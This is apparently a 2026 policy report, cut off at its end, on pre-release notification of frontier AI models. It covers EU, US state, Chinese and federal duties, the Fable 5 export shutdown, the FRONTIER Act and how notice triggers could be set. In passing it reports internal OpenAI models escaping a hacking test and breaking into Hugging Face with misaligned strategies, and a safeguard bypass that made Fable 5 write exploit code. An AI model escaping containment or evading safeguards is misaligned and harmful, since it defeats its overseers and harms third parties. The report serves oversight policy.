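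Formally, companies must file information about a service's algorithm within ten working days *after* launch, and the regulator has 30 working days to process a complete filing. In practice, regulators have required public chatbots to get clearance before launch. The 2023 rules set no deadline for that decision, and reliable figures on the usual wait are scarce. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to the public more than five months later, on August 31, but this is a poor guide to the normal wait because the rules only took effect on August 15. Companies that ignore the rules can face warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service, as well as penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

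### Which duties leave time to act

The table sorts the main duties by how much time they give an overseer before a model's public release. Some filings come early but contain little information about the model, so the last column covers both timing and content.

| Duty | Deadline | What an overseer can do before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold notice | Two weeks after the developer meets the threshold or knows it will | Often has months to ask questions, but starts with almost no facts about risk |
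| EU Framework | Five business days after confirmation, which comes at least two weeks before release | Can study the company's methods for about a week or more |
| EU Model Report | Release day, or up to 15 business days later | Nothing, unless the company sends it early |
| State transparency reports | Release day | Nothing; the duty only ensures publication |
| State internal-risk summaries | Usually every three months | Can raise concerns if a summary happens to arrive before release |
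| New York and Illinois company filings | Before the company develops or operates a covered model | Can check who owns the company, but learns nothing about the model |
| Illinois audit | Every year from 2028 | Can use past findings, but may have none on the new model |
| Chinese assessment and filing | Before public launch, in practice | Can withhold clearance, mainly over content |

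## What have US federal reviews and bills asked of developers?

The US government asks AI developers to share their most capable models before release, but doesn't require it. The last federal reporting requirement, set by a 2023 order on large training runs, ended in 2025, and participation under President Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5, which had just gone on sale. Anthropic switched the model off worldwide for 19 days. Developers deciding whether to volunteer now have to consider that the government can use this power. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would set written rules for such emergency orders, but would still let developers wait until release day to report.

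### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that California, New York and Illinois later used. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

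The order required developers to report their current and planned training, their protections against theft and sabotage, who held the model weights, and how their models performed in safety tests. The government could so learn of a model before training began, as the European Commission can now, but the order gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule.

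Trump repealed Biden's order on January 20, 2025. When he signed his own order the next year, Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The new order is weaker in one respect, since Biden's made reporting compulsory.

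### Testing agreements with CAISI

After the repeal, the government still had its voluntary testing agreements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026.

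Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from other agencies can take part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers can then measure what the model can do, which is hard if it keeps refusing requests.

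NIST's announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period before release. It refers to "voluntary product improvements" but gives no other detail about what happens if CAISI finds a serious problem. The testing gives the government unusually good evidence, but a developer can release the model before the testers finish.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House began planning a more formal process after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them.

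By May the White House had a draft order, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full. It would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before sharing the models with trusted partners. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, Lawfare reported. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

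David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had reportedly taken the industry's objections to Trump the night before. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and that a voluntary process might become compulsory. Some of Trump's other allies wanted more oversight. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

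Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. Its section on reviewing models is nearly identical to the May draft's, except that it changes 90 days to 30 and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the other agencies must consult. The clause against mandatory licensing was already in the draft, so the revision did not add it as a concession to Sacks.

### What the June order offers

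Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order would therefore not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify.

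Under the order, the developer gives the government access to the model, with rules to protect trade secrets and prevent leaks. The order doesn't call for a written report. Developers and officials can choose the trusted partners together, which gives the government some influence over who gets a powerful hacking tool first.

The order sets 30 days as a maximum. A developer that planned to give partners a model on October 1 could offer the government access on September 1, on September 28 or not at all. The 30 days run back from the date partners get access, and the order requires no gap between that date and public release. If the developer released the model publicly on October 3, officials would have had only two days to observe how partners used it before then.

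The order sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn that these developers could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or being chosen as trusted partners.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, liked the voluntary approach but worried about how much discretion the order gives the NSA director. He told the Associated Press that the government could "weaponize" that discretion against companies it was fighting with, and cited Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over a contract.

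### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a week after the order, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

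On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a license to let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, Commerce restricted Fable 5 for something people could already do with other products. This is the company's own account, however, and a government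 official later told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26, Commerce let listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

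Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce". Anthropic promised to give the government wider early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff to work alongside the government's testers.

The surprise came even though the government had early access and had helped test the safeguards before launch. It objected three days after launch because of research by another company. More testing might have found the weakness sooner. But Anthropic had warned at release that some ways around the safeguards would probably turn up, and nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a severity scale that would score a bypass on how much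 it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that such letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

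Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a rule against exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The second is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

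Even if the models fall under those rules, it isn't clear that using one counts as an export. When a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. But this applies only if the company "releases" the technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets only an answer and doesn't see the model's weights or code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

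Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because foreign AI companies collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument weak. Programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from finished software, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished software as a release of technology.

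Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to Commerce. Writing three days after the letter, he considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Commerce on June 18. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains 12 numbered questions, including what evidence the department had and whether other models could do the same things. The members also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the restriction. A drug company whose trial is on hold could answer most of these questions from the FDA's letter. Anthropic said the letter it received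 gave no specific details of the national security concern.

### A framework that few people have read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", and they finished on time, on August 1. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House briefed selected companies the next day. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, so at least some of the main developers seem to have had little part in writing the final text.

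News reports citing people familiar with the briefing describe some of the framework's contents. It covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, which probably includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Xinhua also relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House and the companies might disagree about what counts as state-of-the-art. A developer could then conclude in good faith that its model needed no review when officials thought it did.

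American open-weight models are exempt, according to two reports published after the briefing, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The exemption may not be permanent, since officials might still ask to review an open model whose capabilities jumped. The review therefore starts with models that developers can withdraw and leaves out American open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

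Hess also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, quotes their argument that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. The group, which organized the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the framework as the only federal check on models before deployment.

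Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favors the largest companies, which attended the briefing when smaller and open-source developers mostly did not. A large developer can plan its launch around the review, but a start-up with a model that is good at hacking may not know whom to contact or how long to allow for the review.

The order reduces this disadvantage a little, because any developer can ask officials whether its model is covered. The open-weight exemption also spares many smaller companies. The White House may have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on published questions. But that reason doesn't apply to procedures such as deadlines and contacts, which the White House also withholds. Publishing these would help small developers without revealing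 any of the tests.

### Voluntary review or unofficial licensing?

By October some critics were saying that the system amounted to licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders still don't know which models it covers, who has access to the framework, or whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments. If they may not, the UK AI Security Institute could lose access to those models.

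The White House rejected that description on the day Trump signed the order, posting "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and warning that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. The order states that its section on model review doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

That clause limits officials' powers under the order but not under other laws, so Commerce was able to impose a license requirement under export law ten days later. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

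Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke in terms of permission, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model whose release OpenAI narrowed in June at the government's request was GPT-5.6, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

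The critics are right about a handful of companies. Most developers can release a model without talking to any federal official, and the order gives no one a general power to refuse a release. But a company whose model is very good at hacking has a strong reason to behave as if it needed permission. If it skips the review, it may get a letter like the one Anthropic received and have no published standard to cite in response.

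In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, but argued that the Fable 5 directive didn't meet that standard. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, similarly complained about policy being made by private letter. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but that more regulation doesn't necessarily improve national security.

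### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who signed the June letter to Commerce, is sponsoring the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would write some of these rules into law. The bill is a draft dated July 22, with its number and committee still blank. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports, and it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

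The table compares the bill with the earlier federal measures. None of them has both a fixed lead time and a power to object before release.

| Measure | What the developer provides | When | Power to stop a release | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Reports on training, security and tests | From the planning of a training run | None | None in the order itself | Repealed in January 2025 |
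| May 2026 draft order | Access to the model | Up to 90 days before partners get it | None | None | Trump did not sign it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before partners get it | None in the order itself | None | Signed June 2, 2026; framework unpublished in October |
| Fable 5 directive | License application | After release | Refusal of a license | Penalties under export law | Lifted June 30, 2026 |
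| FRONTIER Act | Public report on each model; private reports on internal use and incidents | By release day; every three months; within 72 hours | Emergency order | Up to $1 million a day for reporting failures, $10 million a day for defying an order | House bill, text of July 22, 2026 |

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places more duties on larger companies, based on their size over the previous three years.

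| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report on each model by release; report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit, summaries of internal risks, and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also ongoing review by a licensed outside verifier |

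The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws treat as small. A start-up that had spent $1.2 billion on its models and earned $60 million over three years would count as large under the bill, but its revenue would be far below the states' threshold of $500 million a year.

As in California, the report on each model is due by deployment, and giving partners access usually counts as deployment. If the partners must keep the model confidential for security reasons, the developer can delay publishing the report but must send it to the Under Secretary by the time the partners get access.

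The government's lead time depends entirely on how the company stages its launch. If a developer gave partners a model on June 1 and the public on July 1, the government would have the report 30 days before general release. It would have gained almost no time with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI promised to paying users within days of partner access.

The Under Secretary would also get more information than California does. Developers could remove sensitive details from a published report, but they would have to send the government the full version. They would have 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline as in New York. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody got hurt. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

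Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a developer that published its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

### Outside verifiers

The biggest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften a bad report before officials saw it.

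Unlike the auditors in Illinois, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, as well as whether it follows its own framework. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is hard to judge, because the benefits may be fairly certain and spread across millions of users, while the risk may be a tiny chance of mass death.

If a new capability made an earlier assessment invalid, the verifier would have seven days to report it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. Such an assessment could amount to a review before release, but only if officials knew a release was coming, and the bill doesn't require the developer to tell them.

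Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. The main pressure on them would be the risk of losing their licenses if models they had assessed turned out to be too dangerous and they hadn't warned about the problem.

### How an emergency order would work

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if there is an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines much as California does. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after notifying the developer and giving it a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue the order without doing this but would have to explain why in writing.

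If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, 2027, the developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of receiving the request, so by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order would expire by April 15. If the Secretary issued a final order that day, it would last until July 14. The Secretary could then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but would have to find each time that the danger was still imminent.

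At the hearing, the government would have to share the information it had relied on and show that it had enough evidence. But the developer couldn't bring an ordinary court challenge until the order became final. In this example, it might have to keep its model offline for more than six weeks before a judge could consider whether the Secretary had acted reasonably. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

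The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. It isn't clear whether the word "new" would exempt the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. If it didn't, the federal report would replace the ones those states require. The ban has no end date, unlike the three-year suspension in the federal discussion draft.

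### Would the bill have changed the Fable 5 case?

The bill would make emergency orders the government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court any attempt to do so by other means.

In Fable 5's case, Commerce would have had to explain how the bypass Amazon found could lead to mass deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could have answered with its evidence that weaker models wrote the same code. It would also have known what it had to do to get the model back, because every order must state the conditions for lifting the order.

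The formal procedure might not have brought the model back any sooner. A ruling after a hearing could take 40 days from the start of the order, and the actual controls ended after 18 days. The procedure protects a company mainly when negotiations fail, or when its relations with the government are worse than Anthropic's turned out to be.

Commerce might also have avoided the procedure. The restriction on other powers applies only when the government acts wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, so Commerce could argue that it acted for a different reason, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it.

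## Which AI releases should have to be notified?

The FRONTIER Act and the laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer can therefore build a frontier model that none of these measures covers. Measured capability is a better guide to danger, but developers may learn what a model can do only weeks before release. The most practical rule would require a brief early notice based on planned computing power and a full notice based on test results. The duty to notify also needs to start before release, because the Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a model that OpenAI used only internally.

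### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Who can verify it | When it becomes known | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (computing power) | An overseer with records of the chips used | Before training, as a plan | Train just under the line, or train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Developer revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | After the year ends | Live on investors' money and delay sales |
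| Measured capability | An overseer that can test the model without its safeguards | After training, sometimes just before release | Test late or half-heartedly |
| Change from the last notified model | An overseer with the old file and new test results | When the developer plans the change | Split one large change into many small ones |

An overseer can check a compute figure without seeing the model. Suppose a developer uses 25,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Together they would reach 10^26 calculations in about 116 days, so an overseer could spot a seriously false figure from a list of chips and dates. Cloud companies have such records for developers that rent their chips. CSIS points out that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put duties on these companies too, but SB 53 applies only to developers.

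### Why the compute line no longer works

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for using compute as a first filter that regulators would update and combine with other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favored combining compute with other measures. SB 53 makes such updates harder. According to the California State Assembly, an amendment removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Department of Technology instead sends the legislature annual recommendations, so any change to coverage requires a new law.

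The compute disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Whether a model falls below the compute threshold depends on which computing the law counts. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including computing used to produce artificial training data.

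*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. The difference matters if a new model builds on an old one, because runs of 7×10^25 and 5×10^25 calculations would together put the model over California's threshold, although neither exceeds it alone.

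Anthropic's statement covers "most" models but doesn't list them. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were trained with fewer. If he is right, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under California law because of its largest models, but it wouldn't owe a release report on the smaller ones. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so Anthropic would still have to notify the EU of any smaller model above 10^25.

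Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 calculations would help for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that developers need about one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take only 10^25 about 15 months from now.

A low threshold also covers many ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to lower it instead, and no fixed threshold can address both concerns for long.

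Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover only 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the overseer's workload steady, but applying the threshold would require knowing the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. An efficient model could also match the most capable models with less than a tenth of the compute, and so would not be covered.

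AB 1, a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, uses the lower fixed threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB*. It would also place outside evaluators inside companies. A threshold of 10^25 makes sense if the notice is only a page or two about the planned run. The overseer could then ignore most models and ask for test results on the few that matter.

### Revenue measures the company, not the model

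Lawmakers added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups. An early version set the threshold at $100 million a year, according to the California State Assembly, and the final law uses $500 million. Auditors can check revenue easily, and the law counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, so splitting the business in two doesn't bring it under the threshold.

But a revenue test can apply too late. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first earned $600 million in 2026 would not count as large until January 2027. A well-funded laboratory could also have a very dangerous model before it earns any revenue.

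The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists other signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI and more than 500 AI staff. The FRONTIER Act's spending test has a similar purpose. These tests would identify rich start-ups sooner, but they still don't measure anything about a particular model. Company size is more useful for deciding how much paperwork a developer can handle than for deciding whether the overseer needs to know about a model.

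### Capability is the right measure, but it comes late

A capability trigger would cover an efficient model and leave out a large but harmless one, but it could take effect too late. OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's "critical" rating only two days before launch, though it had said weeks earlier that it could not rule one out. A duty that began when a developer could no longer rule out a dangerous capability would have given an overseer 27 days' notice instead of two. The FDA uses a similar standard when it puts a drug trial on hold because it "cannot confirm" that the trial is safe.

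Requiring companies to notify unless good tests show that a dangerous capability is absent gives them less reason to test badly, because a weak test leaves the duty in place. If they had to notify only after a test showed danger, they could avoid the duty by testing poorly. The overseer would still have to decide what counts as a good test, and it would need access to a version of the model without safeguards.

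General scores could help an overseer decide which models to examine first. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never given the same tests. But a model with an average overall score might be unusually good at designing viruses, so the overseer would also need separate tests for each serious danger.

Pretraining loss could give earlier warning. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt shared limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they can monitor AI well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning,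 which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking skill. Loss would work better as a reason to test a model early than as proof that it is safe.

### Models used only inside the company

Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic has not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A law triggered by release would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone about these three.

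The Hugging Face break-in shows why that matters. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the AI models involved had escaped from a hacking test, and Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose they were. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". The company first treated the case as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer didn't want, to solve hard tasks.

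Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If a model introduced a subtle flaw into its successor's training, a review of the successor just before release might miss it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might therefore advance very quickly.

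Several proposals address the use of AI to develop new AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they do this (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. SB 27 would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research.

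The burden on developers is a strong objection to a long compulsory wait but a weak one to notice alone. At a rate of three internal models in four months, the company would produce about nine a year. If each notice took 105 hours, the FTC's estimate for its longer merger form, the company would spend 945 hours a year on them, about half of one employee's working year. Safety tests would cost much more, though a careful developer would run most of them anyway. A compulsory 30-day wait before each model would be a far greater burden, because it could hold up research for 270 days a year.

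Companies also worry about secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR's staff still saw that evidence, so the case mainly supports keeping the notices confidential. California already exempts summaries of internal risk from its public records law, according to the California Legislature. But an overseer with every company's research secrets would be an attractive target for spies, which is a reason to ask for test results but not training methods.

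The hardest objection to requiring notification of internal use is that such use has no obvious starting point. One researcher may try an unfinished model, ten colleagues may be using it two days later, and by the next month it may be writing most of the company's code. METR found that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations even with unusually good access. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues more generally that required transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

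Companies already set their own conditions for using models internally, though. OpenAI, for example, ran alignment tests that could have blocked internal use of GPT-6 Astra. A law could require notice before a model first works as an agent on company systems or with internet access. It could require further notice if the model's role then grew sharply, as judged by the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These cover how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

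Even under this rule, notice might have come too late for Hugging Face, because the models escaped during a test. For models that might be very good at hacking, notice would have to come before the first serious hacking test. It would contain few test results, but it could describe how the developer planned to isolate the model.

### Which updates need a new notice?

As an example of how a rule based on changes could work, suppose a developer gives full notice of a model that took 8×10^25 calculations to train, releases it in January 2027 and then makes four changes.

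| Change | California report | Update under the EU code | Notice under a change-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: a fine-tune on legal documents, using 10^22 calculations | No | Probably not | None |
| May: a tool that lets the model browse and run programs | No | Probably | Short |
| July: removal of the filter on dangerous biology questions for all users | No | Almost certainly | Full |
| September: a new version, after 3×10^25 more calculations | Yes | Probably | Full |

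California would require nothing until September, when the model's total training compute reached 1.1×10^26 operations. Yet the July change, which needs no training, might be the most dangerous.

The legal fine-tune needs no notice if the developer reruns its main safety tests and finds no important difference. The developer should keep the results in case the overseer asks for them. If the fine-tune used virology papers instead, or made the model refuse fewer dangerous requests, the developer would have to give notice.

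The new tool leaves the model unchanged but lets it do more, so the developer should repeat the tests with the tool enabled. A short notice is enough if the results stay within the range reported in the original file, much as a company selling more shares files a supplement to its shelf registration. If the results are worse, the developer should file a full notice.

Removing the filter undermines the original notice, because the developer had relied on the filter to argue that the model was safe to release. If only a few partners received the unfiltered model, as with Mythos 5, a short notice naming them and describing how the developer would supervise them could be enough. The September version needs a full notice because further training may have added abilities that the old tests didn't cover.

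Developers would have a reason to split large changes into small ones. If ten updates each raised a model's hacking score by 2%, the total increase would be about 22%, even though no single update looked important. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one for which it filed a full notice, rather than with the previous release.

### Should open-weight models be exempt?

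Early notice is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. The overseer also has to judge what such a model could do without its safeguards. On this view, the exemption Hess reported for American open-weight models wrongly removes the duty where notice is most useful. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not those with systemic risk.

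The argument for an exemption is that open weights support a lot of useful work by people with little money. Academics can study a downloaded model in ways that a company selling access might not allow, and small firms can adapt one without paying a larger competitor for every question. If a university group published 20 fine-tunes a year and each needed a 105-hour notice, the paperwork would take 2,100 hours. That is more than one person's working year, and OpenAI could afford the extra employee far more easily than the university group could.

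American rules would also have limited effect on models released abroad. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 from China, and Americans can download models like it even if American developers have to file notices. If an American model is no more capable than one already available, delaying it would inconvenience its developer and prevent little harm.

Existing laws mostly exempt people who modify someone else's model. Under the definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A laboratory that downloaded a model trained with 2×10^26 calculations and used another 10^23 to fine-tune it would not count as one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.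 California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million.

These exemptions protect researchers, but a cheap fine-tune can still make a model more dangerous. The best time to address that risk is before the original developer releases the weights. The developer could fine-tune the model for hacking or biology, as a malicious user might, and include the results in its notice.

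A fairer trigger for open weights would be whether a model adds to the danger from what people can already download. A developer would owe full notice before publishing a model that might be more capable than the best available weights in hacking, biology or another dangerous field. Most small developers would never reach that level, and the overseer could publish free tests to help them check. A start-up that did would still have to notify, because people could do as much harm with its model as with a large company's.

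## What should a notice contain?

A notice should contain what the overseer needs to decide whether to look at the model more closely, what to test, and whether to ask the developer for a delay. This is mainly test results and enough detail about the tests to judge them. For the most capable models, the notice should also come with pre-release access, because documents alone are not enough. In October 2026, outside testers found a weak safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI corrected it before launch. The overseer should have the same chance to find problems before release.

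### From decisions to contents

The brief early notice needs little more than the planned computing power and dates. The full notice should cover eight things:

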